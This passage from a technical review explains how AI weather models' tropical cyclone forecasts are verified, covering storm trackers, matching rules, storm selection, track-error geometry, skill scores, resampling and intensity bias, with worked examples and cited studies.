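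The rule was designed for a reanalysis, where the storms should be close to their recorded positions. A five-day forecast can be far more than 300 km off and still be a forecast of the right storm. Chalumeau and colleagues therefore match on only the first four positions, which cover 36 hours. All four times must appear in the storm's IBTrACS record, and the average distance between the forecast and recorded positions must be under 500 km. Any later drift doesn't affect the match and is counted in the track error.

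A distance limit at every lead time would hide that drift. Suppose a forecast is 100 km off on day one, 200 km on day three and 400 km on day five, for a mean error of 233 km. If every position more than 300 km off counts as a missing storm, the day-five error is left out and the mean falls to 150 km, even though the forecast is the same.

### How much depends on the tracker

Bourdin and colleagues ran four trackers on the same 40 years of ERA5 and compared the results with IBTrACS. Many of the false alarms were midlatitude storms, so they added a filter that removes tracks poleward of the subtropical jet, a band of strong westerly wind high in the atmosphere.

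| Tracker | Main quantity it searches | Recorded storms found, after filter | False-alarm rate before filter | False-alarm rate after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UZ (the TempestExtremes settings above) | Pressure | 74% | 18% | 9% |
| CNRM | Pressure | 74% | 60% | 15% |
| OWZ | Rotation and humidity | 76% | 28% | 25% |
| TRACK | Rotation | 84% | 50% | 36% |

TRACK finds the most storms and also has the most false alarms. Its storms typically last about 15 days, compared with 5 to 10 for UZ and CNRM, so a count of storms, or of the days they last, depends heavily on the tracker. All four trackers show that ERA5's storms are too weak, so that finding doesn't depend heavily on which one is used. Bourdin and colleagues advise against averaging the results of many trackers and recommend choosing one or a few whose strengths and weaknesses are well understood.

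The filter lowered the detection rate by at most 1 percentage point, but it needs winds averaged over 30 days, which a 15-day forecast doesn't provide on its own. An alternative filter checks each storm's structure and needs only the current map. It removed about as many false alarms but lowered the detection rate by 3 to 7 percentage points.

The same tracker can give different detection and false-alarm rates on the same reanalysis. Before filtering, Bourdin and colleagues found 75% of storms with UZ and had 18% false alarms. Zarzycki and colleagues had earlier reported 78% and 14%, because they prepared the IBTrACS records slightly differently.

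Comparisons on actual forecasts are harder to find. In the best of them, DeMaria and colleagues applied their tracker to the 2023 forecasts of GFS, the main US physics-based model, and compared it with the tracker GFS uses in daily operations. Track errors, detection rates and intensity errors were almost identical. However, the team had adjusted its tracker's settings by comparing the two trackers' positions, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. Following a storm from a known position is also easier than deciding which lows on a global map are tropical cyclones, which probably explains much of the difference from Bourdin's result.

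Gomez and colleagues did not use a tracker in their 2025 study, so a tracker could not influence their intensity forecast. They estimated from past storms how far a cyclone was likely to travel, and gave their network the weather over an area large enough to contain it. However, this method produces no track to score.

Trackers can also be trained. *ByteStorm* (Donno, Elia and colleagues, 2025) uses one neural network to decide whether a square of the map contains a cyclone centre and another to locate it, without fixed pressure or warm-core thresholds. In ERA5, it found 60% of tropical depressions and 94% of Category 5 storms. Its results still depended on the input data. With the Japanese reanalysis JRA-3Q, it found more storms in some regions but also raised more false alarms, especially in the South Pacific.

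### One reanalysis, two storm counts

The clearest example of a technical choice changing the result is in McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*. ACE2.5-ERA5, the successor to ACE2-ERA5, is an AI model that simulates climate over years or decades. Both models use grid cells of 1 degree (about 110 km), so their developers had to convert ERA5 to a coarser grid. They interpolated between ERA5's values for the older model and averaged the ERA5 cells inside each large cell for the newer one.

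TempestExtremes found 51.0 tropical cyclones a year in the interpolated version of ERA5 and 65.4 in the averaged version, for the same years and with the same settings. The counts differ because of the closed-contour test. For a weak cyclone with a central pressure of 1004 hPa, the test requires the pressure to reach 1006 hPa all the way around the centre. Interpolation adds a little noise, and if the noise lowers the pressure to 1005.8 hPa on one side, the storm fails the test at that time step. If it fails at too many time steps, its track is too short to count.

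The rules for finding and counting storms matter when researchers judge the models. In a ten-year run, the six-hourly version of the new model produced 60.0 storms a year and the old model produced 66.2.

| Model | Storms a year | Against averaged ERA5 (65.4) | Against interpolated ERA5 (51.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2.5-ERA5, six-hourly | 60.0 | 8% too few | 18% too many |
| ACE2-ERA5 | 66.2 | 1% too many | 30% too many |

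McGibbon and colleagues compare each model with the version of ERA5 it was trained on, and find that the new model produces 8% too few storms and the old one 30% too many. That is the fairest comparison, because the noise affects both model and reference. If they had used averaged ERA5 for both, the old model would have looked better. The effect is probably smaller on the 0.25-degree grids that most AI forecast models use, but weak storms near a threshold could be miscounted on any grid. A forecast and its reference should go through the same regridding before tracking.

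### How losing storms can improve a score

Track error can be measured only for storms that the tracker finds in the forecast, so a model's mean error can be lower because its forecasts miss the difficult ones. Suppose two models each forecast the same 100 storms. The tracker finds 95 of them in Model A's forecasts, with a mean track error of 210 km, and 70 in Model B's, with a mean error of 180 km. Model B appears 30 km more accurate, but its mean leaves out 30 storms, while Model A's leaves out 5.

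All of B's 70 storms are also among A's 95, and on those 70 A's mean error is 170 km. So A is the more accurate model wherever the two can be compared. Its average is worse because it also includes 25 storms that B lost:

(95 × 210 − 70 × 170) / 25 = 322 km

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Storms found | 95 | 70 |
| Mean error on all storms it found | 210 km | 180 km |
| Mean error on the 70 storms both found | 170 km | 180 km |
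| Mean error on the 25 storms only A found | 322 km | no value |

Scoring both models on the 70 storms they share is a homogeneous comparison, meaning that every model is scored on the same forecasts. It ranks the models correctly here, but it gives A no credit for the other 25 storms, where a forecast with an error of 322 km may be much more useful than one with no storm at all. The shared set can also shrink with each added model. If a third model found only 40 storms, A and B would be compared on those 40 or fewer, which would probably be the easiest.

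Another solution is to assign each lost storm a fixed error. If that error is 500 km, A's mean over all 100 storms is about 225 km and B's is 276 km. The ranking depends on the value chosen, since B would still have the lower mean with anything below 294 km.

In *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested their ensemble model, Pangu-Bayes, on 90 tropical cyclones from 2023. Whenever a model lost a storm, they filled the gap with persistence, a forecast in which the storm keeps its starting position and strength. The penalty for losing a storm therefore depends on how far the storm moves and how much its strength changes. After five days, the position error would be 3,000 km for a typhoon moving steadily at 25 km/h, but only about 220 km for a storm drifting at one knot, as Melissa was on 25 October. Losing a slow storm thus adds little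 track error, and persistence can even give a better intensity than a model whose storms are too weak.

Pangu-Bayes had a 52% smaller position error than the competing models, averaged over those models and over lead times up to five days. This figure reflects both more accurate positions and fewer lost storms. Hu and colleagues also calculated the error using only the forecasts in which each model kept the storm, and report that the advantage did not come simply from leaving out difficult cases. Publishing both results, along with the detection rates, is good practice.

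Lost storms distort pressure errors too. A forecast storm that is much too weak may fail the tracker's tests and drop out of the average, so the average understates the model's weak bias. A model whose storms are only slightly too weak could have all of them counted and score worse than a model whose weakest storms were dropped.

Accepting almost any low as a cyclone is an easy way to detect more storms, but it also adds false alarms. Suppose model A also produced 40 storms that never existed and model B produced 5. False alarms would then make up 40 of the 135 storms A forecast, or 30%, and 5 of the 75 B forecast, or 7%. A port that closes for every forecast storm might prefer B, even though B misses more storms and places the others less accurately.

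### Which storms enter the test

Researchers also choose storms before any tracker runs, and some remove more afterwards.

| Study | Storms scored | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| *EMFormer* | 10 from 2024 | Chosen for their intensity and representative tracks in the western Pacific and East Asia |
| *Pangu-Weather* | 88 from 2018 | Named storms present in both IBTrACS and ECMWF's forecasts |
| Kossaifi and colleagues | 46 of 118 from 2020 | Lifetime of at least seven days |
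| Chalumeau and colleagues | 106 of 125 from 2021–2023 | Peak wind of at least 64 knots; at least ten members of every model contain the storm at five or more shared lead times |

Ten hand-picked storms are useful illustrations but weak evidence about a model's average error, because choosing a different ten could easily change how the models rank.

*Pangu-Weather* excluded any storm that ECMWF's forecasts missed, so neither ECMWF's failure nor any success by Pangu-Weather on that storm counted. Chalumeau and colleagues similarly drop a storm for every model if too few members of any one model's ensemble contain it. However, they publish detection rates for all 125 storms. These rates include a useful check on the tracker, which failed to find about 6% of the storms even in ERA5.

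Kossaifi and colleagues had a sensible reason for requiring each storm to last seven days. Without that rule, the error at day one would come from all the storms and the error at day seven only from those that lasted, so a change in error with lead time could reflect a change in which storms were counted. But the rule removed 72 of 118 storms, and nobody knows on the first day how long a storm will last. It also excludes storms that form two days before landfall, which leave little time for warnings. An alternative is to keep every storm and report the number of cases at each lead time.

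A test that includes only storms whose actual peak reached a minimum strength can miss a model's tendency to make weaker storms too strong. If 30 of a season's 60 tropical storms become hurricanes, a model that turns all 60 into hurricanes will correctly predict that every storm in a hurricanes-only test becomes one, and the 30 storms it exaggerated will not be scored.

The start time also affects how hard the test is. Chalumeau and colleagues start one forecast per storm, 12 hours or slightly more before the first wind report in IBTrACS, when there may be only a weak low. Kossaifi and colleagues start at the first report. Both are harder tests than starting from a mature hurricane, and both use hindsight, because a warning service doesn't know that a storm's first report is 12 hours away. Hu and colleagues start forecasts twice a day, which gives many more cases. But forecasts of one storm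 started 12 hours apart tend to have similar errors, so 20 forecasts of one typhoon are much weaker evidence than one forecast each of 20 typhoons. Kossaifi and colleagues used a single start per storm for this reason.

All four studies in the table begin with storms that happened, so they can't measure how often a model forecasts a storm that never forms. As Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge, testing whether a model gives the right probability of a cyclone requires forecasts for periods without one. Researchers would have to run the model on every day of a season, track every storm it produced, and decide whether each storm missing from the best tracks was a false alarm or a real low too weak to be recorded there.

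## Measuring track error

Track error is the distance between a storm's forecast centre and its reference centre. It is easy to calculate once a tracker has found the storm in the forecast and researchers have matched it to a recorded storm. Averaging the error over many forecasts and comparing models fairly is harder.

### The distance between two centres

A degree of longitude covers 111 km at the equator but only 101 km at 25 degrees north, so subtracting coordinates is not enough. Researchers use the great-circle distance, the shortest route over a sphere. Gomez and colleagues give the usual formula in TCBench:

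a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2)

d = 2r × arcsin(√a)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the reference and forecast centres, Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and r is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km.

In an invented example, a hurricane's reference centre is at 25.0°N 80.0°W, off southern Florida, and its forecast centre is at 25.6°N 79.2°W. The centres differ by 0.6 degrees of latitude and 0.8 degrees of longitude, so *a* is about 0.0000673 and the track error *d* is about 104 km.

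### Too fast, too slow, left or right

Researchers split the distance between the forecast and actual storm positions into an along-track error, measured in the direction the storm is moving, and a cross-track error, measured at right angles to it. They separate the two because a forecast storm that is 104 km too far along the right path arrives early, while one that is 104 km to the side may hit the wrong city.

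The split requires the storm's heading. Gomez and colleagues take it from the reference position six hours earlier to the current one. If α is the angle, measured clockwise, from that heading to the direction of the forecast centre, then

along-track error = d × cos α

cross-track error = d × sin α

The along-track error is positive when the forecast storm is ahead of the real one and negative when it is behind. The cross-track error is positive when the forecast storm is to the right of the real storm's track.

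The invented hurricane is heading north-west, or 315°. The forecast centre is 67 km north and 80 km east of the reference centre, on a bearing of about 50°. Measured clockwise from the heading, that bearing is 50 − 315 = −265°, or 95°. The along-track error is therefore about −9 km and the cross-track error about +104 km. The model forecast the storm's speed almost correctly but placed its path too far to the right.

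The sign convention for cross-track error differs between publications. The Met Office counts an error as positive to the right of the track in the northern hemisphere and to the left in the southern, so for a storm moving west, a positive value means the forecast was too close to the pole in either hemisphere. TCBench counts errors to the right of the track as positive in both hemispheres, so its sign for a southern-hemisphere forecast is the opposite of the Met Office's.

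The split is also unreliable for very slow storms. At one knot, a storm moves only 11 km in six hours, so an error of a few kilometres in either reference position can change the heading by tens of degrees. Calculating the heading from the position 12 hours earlier makes it steadier, but that position doesn't exist at the start of a track.

### From kilometres to hours

Dividing the along-track error by the storm's speed converts it into time:

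timing error = along-track error / speed

If the invented hurricane is moving at 20 km/h, its 9 km lag corresponds to a little under half an hour. A 100 km lag would correspond to five hours at that speed but 54 hours at one knot.

This is the error in arrival time only if the storm crosses the coast at a right angle. Suppose the coast runs from north to south, as Florida's east coast roughly does, and both the real and the forecast hurricane keep moving north-west at 20 km/h. They approach the coast at only 14 km/h, because part of their motion is northward. The forecast storm starts 80 km farther east, so it arrives nearly six hours late, and it comes ashore 147 km too far north. Almost all of the delay comes from the cross-track error. For people on that coast, a late forecast is more dangerous than an early one, because the real storm arrives before they expect it.

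### How small an error can be measured

Most AI weather models use a 0.25-degree grid, so a tracker that reports the grid point nearest to the storm's centre can misplace the centre by up to half the diagonal of a grid cell. At 25 degrees north, where a cell measures 27.8 by 25.2 km, this error can reach nearly 19 km and averages about 10 km. A tracker can reduce it by estimating where the pressure minimum lies between grid points.

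Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report* that the National Hurricane Center deliberately smooths its best tracks, the reference for measuring track error, to remove brief wobbles. Even when aircraft have located a hurricane's eye very accurately, the best track for that time can put it 5–10 miles (8–16 km) or more away.

Rounding positions to the grid matters mainly in the first day or two of a forecast. The squares of independent errors add, so 10 km of rounding error turns a 60 km error into about 61 km. But for a single short forecast, a 10 km gap between two models could come entirely from the grid.

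### Why average offsets look so small

Each season the Met Office publishes the track errors of its physics-based global model. These are some of its figures for the south-west Indian Ocean in 2025–26:

| Lead time | Forecasts | Mean distance | Mean along-track error | Mean cross-track error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 108 | 33 km | +3 km | +5 km |
| 24 hours | 86 | 63 km | −8 km | +12 km |
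| 72 hours | 58 | 149 km | −42 km | +35 km |
| 120 hours | 35 | 320 km | −94 km | −87 km |
| 168 hours | 18 | 606 km | −152 km | +241 km |

At 120 hours the forecast centre was on average 320 km from the real one, but the mean offset was 94 km behind and, in this hemisphere, 87 km to the right. Those two components combine to 128 km, which is less than 320 km because errors in opposite directions cancel when the offsets are averaged. If one forecast puts a storm 300 km ahead and another puts it 300 km behind, the mean along-track error is zero but the mean distance is 300 km.

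Misses in opposite directions cancel in a mean signed error, so it measures bias, the tendency to miss in the same direction, while the mean distance measures how large the misses are. Treating the mean signed error of −94 km as the typical miss would understate the size of the misses by more than two-thirds. Gomez and colleagues avoid the cancellation by averaging the absolute values of the two components, but those averages can't show bias.

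Sometimes most of the errors point the same way. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* reports that in the north-west Pacific in 2025, the same model's forecast positions were off by an average of 477 km at 120 hours, with a mean along-track error of −343 km. Its storms consistently moved too slowly. Forecasters can't correct for scatter, but they can allow for a bias like this if it persists from season to season.

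### Skill against a simple baseline

An error of 200 km may be poor for a storm moving steadily west and excellent for one about to turn sharply. Skill adjusts for this by comparing the forecast's error with that of a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, one as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0%, and a less accurate one has negative skill. The National Hurricane Center's baseline for tracks is CLIPER5, short for climatology and persistence over five days. It combines how past storms in the region moved with how the present storm is moving, and uses no information about the current atmosphere.

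The Met Office uses the same type of baseline. At 24 hours, its model's mean error was slightly larger around Australia (65 km) than in the south-west Indian Ocean (63 km), but its skill was also higher (72% compared with 69%). Those figures imply baseline errors of about 232 km around Australia and 203 km in the south-west Indian Ocean, so the Australian storms were harder to forecast and the model improved on the baseline by a slightly larger percentage there.

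A model's skill depends on the baseline used. In TCBench, persistence (the storm keeps its speed and direction) had a mean error of about 1,700 km at 120 hours for North Atlantic storms of 2023. A forecast based on the average motion of past storms in the basin had a mean error of about 1,300 km. A model with a mean error of 650 km would have a skill of 62% against persistence and 50% against average motion.

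CLIPER5 is also an imperfect measure of forecast difficulty. Cangialosi and colleagues report that for 1990–2009, its errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in the center's official track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. They consider it suitable for a whole season and probably less useful for a single storm. CLIPER5 also has substantially smaller errors when it starts from best-track data than when it starts from real-time estimates, so a fair test starts the model and the baseline from the same kind of data.

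### Scoring models on the same forecasts

The National Hurricane Center publishes only homogeneous comparisons, which score every model on the same set of forecasts. To keep that set from shrinking too far, it leaves out any model whose forecasts were missing more than a third of the time. Even so, including one model can remove whole storms from the comparison. The center's 2025 Atlantic comparison omits the season's first two storms because Google DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

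Forecasts from two models can't always be matched exactly by start time. *GraphCast* (2022), which introduced the model of that name, compares it with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The GraphCast forecasts started at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC, but the archive held ECMWF's storm tracks only for forecasts that started at 00:00 and 12:00. The developers therefore paired each GraphCast forecast with the ECMWF forecasts that started six hours before and after it, at the same lead time. This is a reasonable compromise, though the paired forecasts were for times six hours apart.

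Gomez and colleagues chose not to use a homogeneous sample, because with many models the most restrictive one would decide which storms counted. As a result, each model's average covers a different set of cases. For the North Atlantic, TCBench could score the simple baselines at about 5,500 forecast times, AIFS at 3,000–4,000, and WeatherNext Cyclones at 2,000 at most. A low count may only mean that fewer forecasts were available, but because the cases differ, a small difference between two averages is weak evidence about which model is better.

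Scores from different agencies are even harder to compare. The hurricane center includes tropical depressions, while the Met Office starts scoring only once a system reaches tropical-storm strength. Cangialosi and colleagues found that track errors are smaller, on average, for storms that are stronger at the start of the forecast. The Met Office's rule should therefore make its errors look somewhat lower.

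An ensemble's track error can be either the error of its members' average position or the average of their individual errors. If one member puts a storm 100 km to the left of its true position and another puts it 100 km to the right, their average position has no error, but their average error is 100 km. The hurricane center scores the average position of Google DeepMind's ensemble, whereas TCBench averages the members' errors when it compares ensembles with single forecasts. Both methods are valid, but TCBench's makes an ensemble's track error larger.

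### Means, medians and very large errors

Track errors can't be negative, but they can be very large, so a few poor forecasts can raise the mean well above the median. If nine forecasts are off by 100 km and the tenth is off by 1,100 km, the mean error is 200 km and the median is 100 km. The difference was smaller in the hurricane center's official Atlantic forecasts for 2021–2025, but the mean was still higher than the median at every lead time because of a few very poor forecasts, such as those for Philippe in 2023.

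GraphCast's developers chose the median track error as their main score before they saw the results on the test storms. In trials on storms from 2016 and 2017, a few large errors had dominated the mean, and many of them came from an early version of the tracker, not the weather model.

The median error summarizes a typical forecast well but doesn't show how large the worst errors are. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of One2N with Pangu-Weather, Pangu-Weather's position errors seven days into forecasts of two 2023 typhoons, Haikui and Bolaven, were 2,354 and 2,536 km, against 195 and 424 km for One2N. Halving those two Pangu-Weather errors might not have changed its median. Forecasts like these may matter more to a warning service than the typical case, so a study should publish the mean, the median and a high percentile, such as the error that only one forecast in ten exceeds.

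### Why twenty forecasts are not twenty tests

Successive forecasts of one storm tend to have similar errors, which statisticians call serial correlation. *Serial correlation of tropical cyclone track and intensity forecasts* (2021) reports that in earlier studies, with forecasts 12 or 24 hours apart, only every other forecast was independent, so twenty forecasts counted as about ten independent ones. The hurricane center now issues a forecast every six hours, which probably makes the errors of successive forecasts even more alike.

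Treating every forecast as independent makes an average look more certain than it is. A simple remedy is to resample whole storms:

1. List the storms that have at least one forecast at the chosen lead time.
2. Draw the same number of storms at random from the list. A storm can come up more than once.
3. Pool all the errors from the storms drawn, counting a storm's errors twice if it came up twice, and take their mean or median.
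4. Repeat this thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

*GraphCast* gives a small example in which storm A has errors of 50, 100 and 150 km, storm B has 300 and 200 km, and storm C has 100 and 100 km. The mean of all seven errors is 143 km. If three storms are drawn with replacement and the draw is A, A and B, there are eight errors, with a mean of 137.5 km.

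With three storms there are only 27 possible draws. Their means run from 100 km, whenever B is missing, to 250 km, when B comes up three times, and the 95% interval covers that whole range. Resampling the seven errors one at a time would give an interval about a quarter narrower, because it ignores the fact that both large errors came from the same storm. (No interval based on three storms deserves much trust.)

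The same reasoning applies to the Met Office's mean along-track error of −94 km. Judging by the mean distance of 320 km, individual along-track errors probably vary by about 250 km. If all 35 forecasts were independent, the standard error of the mean, a measure of its uncertainty, would be about 42 km, and −94 km would look like a real slow bias. But the basin had only 11 storms all season. If forecasts of the same storm were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be at least 75 km, and −94 km could easily be chance. The actual correlation is somewhere between these two cases. The cross-track error is clearly unstable too, going from −41 km at 144 hours to +241 km at 168.

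To compare two models, researchers should resample the differences between their errors on the same forecasts. Suppose model A's errors on three storms are 100, 200 and 600 km, and model B's are 120, 225 and 630 km. The separate confidence intervals for the two mean errors would overlap almost completely, even though B's error was 20 to 30 km larger on every storm. The mean difference is much more certain than either mean error because a storm that is hard for one model to forecast is usually hard for the other.

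### Results across ocean basins

Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana (2025), in *Evaluating Global Machine Learning Models for Tropical Cyclone Dynamics and Thermodynamics*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet on 50 tropical cyclones from 2022, ten in each of five basins. They picked the storms at random, except in the North Indian Ocean, where only ten were available, and left out any that lasted less than four days. They compared these four AI models with physics-based models from the United States, ECMWF and the Met Office, and checked every position against IBTrACS.

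The AI models' track errors, averaged over the storms, were below 200 km at 96 hours, and in most basins they were smaller than those of the physics-based models. All the models had similar errors in the eastern Pacific. In the western Pacific the errors grew fastest and varied most, and GraphCast performed poorly there, as did the three physics-based models. Sahu and colleagues attribute this largely to one storm, Meari, whose turn those models failed to predict.

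With ten storms in a basin, one missed turn can change the models' ranking, so the overall result is more convincing than the ranking in any one basin. The study's error bars show the spread of individual errors, from the 20th to the 80th percentile, and are not confidence intervals for the mean. The comparison may also favour the AI models, because they started from ERA5 data, which gives a forecast some benefit from later observations, while the physics-based forecasts came from an archive of operational runs.

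Other tests broadly agree that AI models forecast tracks well:

- *GraphCast* reports smaller mean errors than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast from two to five days ahead, on storms of 2018–2021. The difference held up when the developers resampled by storm. They had, however, tuned their tracker on earlier GraphCast forecasts, while ECMWF's tracks came from its own tracker.
- TCBench covers 89 storms from 2023 in six basins. WeatherNext Cyclones had the lowest errors at most lead times, and GenCast was about level with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Only AIFS produced a forecast that could be scored in more than half of all cases.
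- ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes AIFS as substantially better than the centre's physics-based model at predicting where tropical cyclones are and where they will go.

Some developers express the improvement as extra lead time. If a model's four-day forecasts are as accurate as a rival's three-day forecasts, the model has gained a day. The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones report an average gain of a day or more over leading operational models, in an abstract quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. That average covers storms worldwide from 2023 to 2025, but it includes strength and size as well as track.

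Pangu-Weather did well in the study by Sahu and colleagues but badly in the one by Tan and colleagues, which used 185 forecasts of 84 storms. In the second study, One2N's median error was 16.5% smaller than Pangu-Weather's after one day and 44.2% smaller after three. One2N was also closer to the real storm in 60.5% to 87.0% of the matched forecasts, depending on lead time, so its advantage did not come from a few very bad Pangu-Weather forecasts. The results probably differ partly because the two teams ran different versions of Pangu-Weather, one with six-hour steps and the other with three-hour steps. They also used different years, trackers and input data. A track error therefore applies to a particular setup, which the model's name alone doesn't identify.

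### Strength and landfall

A low mean track error is good evidence that a model forecasts the winds that steer storms well, at least for storms that resemble those in the test and don't disappear from the forecast. It is much weaker evidence that the model forecasts storm strength well. Chalumeau and colleagues checked whether ensemble members with larger track errors also had larger intensity errors. For the AI models, the correlation between track error and central-pressure error was 0.39–0.43 for storms of 2021–2023 and 0.47–0.50 for those of 2025. The correlation between track error and wind error was lower. Even at 0.50, differences in track error account for only a quarter of the variation in pressure error, and members with similar track errors had a wide range of intensity errors.

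The average track error also gives a 50 km error in mid-ocean the same weight as a 50 km error at landfall. The mid-ocean error may affect nobody, but at landfall it can put the forecast eyewall of a compact hurricane like Melissa over the wrong town.

*Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a public test set for high-impact weather, scores tropical cyclone forecasts at landfall. It measures the errors in location and timing for each storm's first landfall. By these measures, AI models had mixed results against ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, and the pattern differed between the eastern and western hemispheres. For Typhoon Yagi, early forecasts from all the AI models matched the eventual track poorly, at the stage when people on the coast would have had the most time to prepare.

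## Measuring central-pressure and wind error

Once a tracker has found a storm in a forecast, researchers read the storm's strength from the same maps and compare it with the best track. Most AI weather models have been far worse at predicting strength than position. Recent experiments explain much of this weakness, and some newer systems largely correct it.

### Reading a storm's strength from the maps

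The procedure is the same at each lead time:

1. Take the forecast centre from the tracker.
2. Find the lowest sea-level pressure at or near that centre. This is the forecast central pressure.
3. Check the wind at a height of 10 metres in every grid cell within a fixed search radius, and keep the highest value. This is the forecast maximum wind.
4. Convert the wind to the best track's definition, for example by dividing it by 0.88.
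5. Subtract the best-track pressure and wind for the same time.

If the forecast storm is too weak, its pressure error is positive and its wind error is negative.

The search radius differs between studies. Gomez and colleagues use 2 degrees (about 220 km) in TCBench, while DeMaria and colleagues use 300 km in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*. A small radius can miss the strongest wind, because AI models tend to spread a storm's ring of wind outward. Hurricanes Dora and Lee of 2023 each stayed at nearly the same strength for a day, but in Pangu-Weather's forecasts for those days the inner winds dropped quickly and the ring widened. A large radius can pick up wind from a front or a neighbouring storm, which makes a weak forecast storm look stronger than it is. Pressure is less sensitive to the radius because its minimum lies at the centre.

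A maximum also depends on a single grid cell, so one bad cell can make it wrong. From more than 1,200 forecasts, DeMaria and colleagues removed three in which the first version of FourCastNet produced winds above 500 knots. They reasoned that any forecaster would have spotted the fault at once.

### Bias and mean absolute error

Researchers usually summarise the errors with two averages:

bias = mean of (forecast − observed)

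mean absolute error = mean of |forecast − observed|

As with track errors, misses in opposite directions cancel in the bias but not in the mean absolute error. Here are six invented forecasts of maximum wind:

| Storm | Observed | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 knots | 60 knots | +20 knots |
| B | 45 knots | 65 knots | +20 knots |
| C | 50 knots | 65 knots | +15 knots |
| D | 90 knots | 85 knots | −5 knots |
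| E | 110 knots | 90 knots | −20 knots |
| F | 130 knots | 100 knots | −30 knots |

The mean absolute error is 18 knots, but the bias is zero because the model makes weak storms too strong and strong storms too weak, and the errors cancel. Splitting the results at hurricane strength (64 knots) gives a bias of +18 knots for storms A to C and −18 knots for D to F. A town that relied on the forecast for storm F would have prepared for a Category 3 hurricane, but the storm was a Category 4.

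If the mean absolute error equals the size of the bias, every error has the same sign, but if it is much larger, positive and negative errors are cancelling in the bias.

Splitting cases by observed strength can make an unbiased forecast look biased. Suppose a weather situation leads to a 100-knot storm half the time and a 140-knot storm the other half, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. A forecast of 120 knots every time has no bias overall, but its bias is −20 knots for the storms that reached 140 and +20 knots for those that stopped at 100. Any imperfect forecast will tend to look too weak for the storms that turned out strongest. It therefore helps to group the cases by forecast strength as well, and check how strong the storms were when the model predicted 120 knots. Comparing several models on the same strong storms also helps, because the same effect applies to all of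 them.

The same problem applies to rapid intensification, a rise in maximum wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. These cases need their own score because they leave people little time to prepare and are too rare to have much effect on an average.

### Four AI models on the storms of 2023

DeMaria and colleagues did one of the first thorough tests of AI models under the National Hurricane Center's scoring rules. They ran GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet on every northern-hemisphere tropical cyclone from May to November 2023, starting each forecast from the US operational analysis. All but the older FourCastNet predicted tracks about as accurately as ECMWF's physics-based model, one of the best available.

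The AI models' wind errors grew quickly and levelled off at about 40 knots after three days. The bias was almost as large as the mean absolute error, so nearly every forecast was too weak. The errors of the US and ECMWF physics-based models grew slowly.

The AI models still forecast wind speed poorly after a standard adjustment. Because a new model run arrives too late for the next official forecast, the hurricane center takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current strength. If the old run gives 70 knots for a storm that now has 100, the procedure adds 30 knots to that value and to the later ones. This removed part of the models' weak bias, but in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, all four had larger wind errors than a statistical baseline that uses only climatology and persistence.

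Forecasters often average the forecasts of several models. When DeMaria and colleagues added all four AI models to such an average, its five-day track error fell by 11%, but its wind error rose at every lead time.

TCBench reports slightly better results for the raw forecasts, also for 2023. Most models did worse than simple baselines at short lead times but better from about three days on. Its baselines are simpler than the hurricane center's, and its scores leave out cases in which the tracker found no storm. Both studies evaluate models that predate much of the work on intensity, so their results are better read as a record of those models than as an assessment of current systems.

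### ECMWF's test of three training schemes

In January 2026, Philippé and colleagues published an experiment on how training affects the strength of forecast storms. It focused on rollout, the second stage of training for AIFS Single, in which the model trains on chains of up to 12 forecast steps. Rollout uses operational analyses, whereas the first, single-step stage uses ERA5.

Philippé and colleagues trained three models of nearly the same design as AIFS Single. One went through only the first stage of training. The other two also trained on operational analyses, one with rollout and one without. All three started their forecasts from ECMWF's operational analysis. The team checked the forecasts against IBTrACS for storms worldwide from 2022 to 2024, using the same cases for every model, and compared the results with those of the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model.

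| Training | Track error | Central pressure | Cyclone Mocha (observed: 944 hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 only, single steps | Similar to the IFS | Clearly too weak from 12 hours on | No figure given |
| Then operational analyses, with rollout | Much better than the IFS | Far too weak, and worse than the IFS | 971 hPa |
| Then operational analyses, without rollout | Most of the improvement kept | Similar to the IFS, and better beyond 36 hours | 946 hPa |
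| None (the IFS itself) | | | 959 hPa |

Cyclone Mocha, in the Bay of Bengal, shows the difference in a single storm. The forecasts started on 9 May 2023 and were for four days later, about a day before the storm reached Myanmar. The central pressure was 27 hPa too high in the model with rollout, 15 hPa too high in the IFS and only 2 hPa too high in the model without rollout. Farther from the centre, the pressure field without rollout looked much like that of the IFS, so the model had reached 946 hPa at the centre without lowering the pressure across the whole region.

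The average over three years of storms is much stronger evidence than Mocha, which the team chose as an illustration. The observed 944 hPa is an estimate, and a grid-cell average should be somewhat higher than the true central pressure, so a match within 2 hPa may be partly luck. The 25 hPa gap between the two AI models is harder to attribute to luck.

Dropping rollout made the model less accurate at predicting the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, especially at long lead times, though it was still more accurate than the IFS. Developers who choose a training scheme by such headline scores will therefore tend to choose the one that weakens storms. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* acknowledges that more aggressive rollout could have raised the headline scores, but the developers settled on what they call a subjective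 compromise between accuracy and realism.

### Why the storms come out weak

The errors in central pressure and wind have at least four causes: the coarse grid, the weak storms in ERA5, the squared-error penalty used in training, and rollout. They overlap, but several experiments help separate them.

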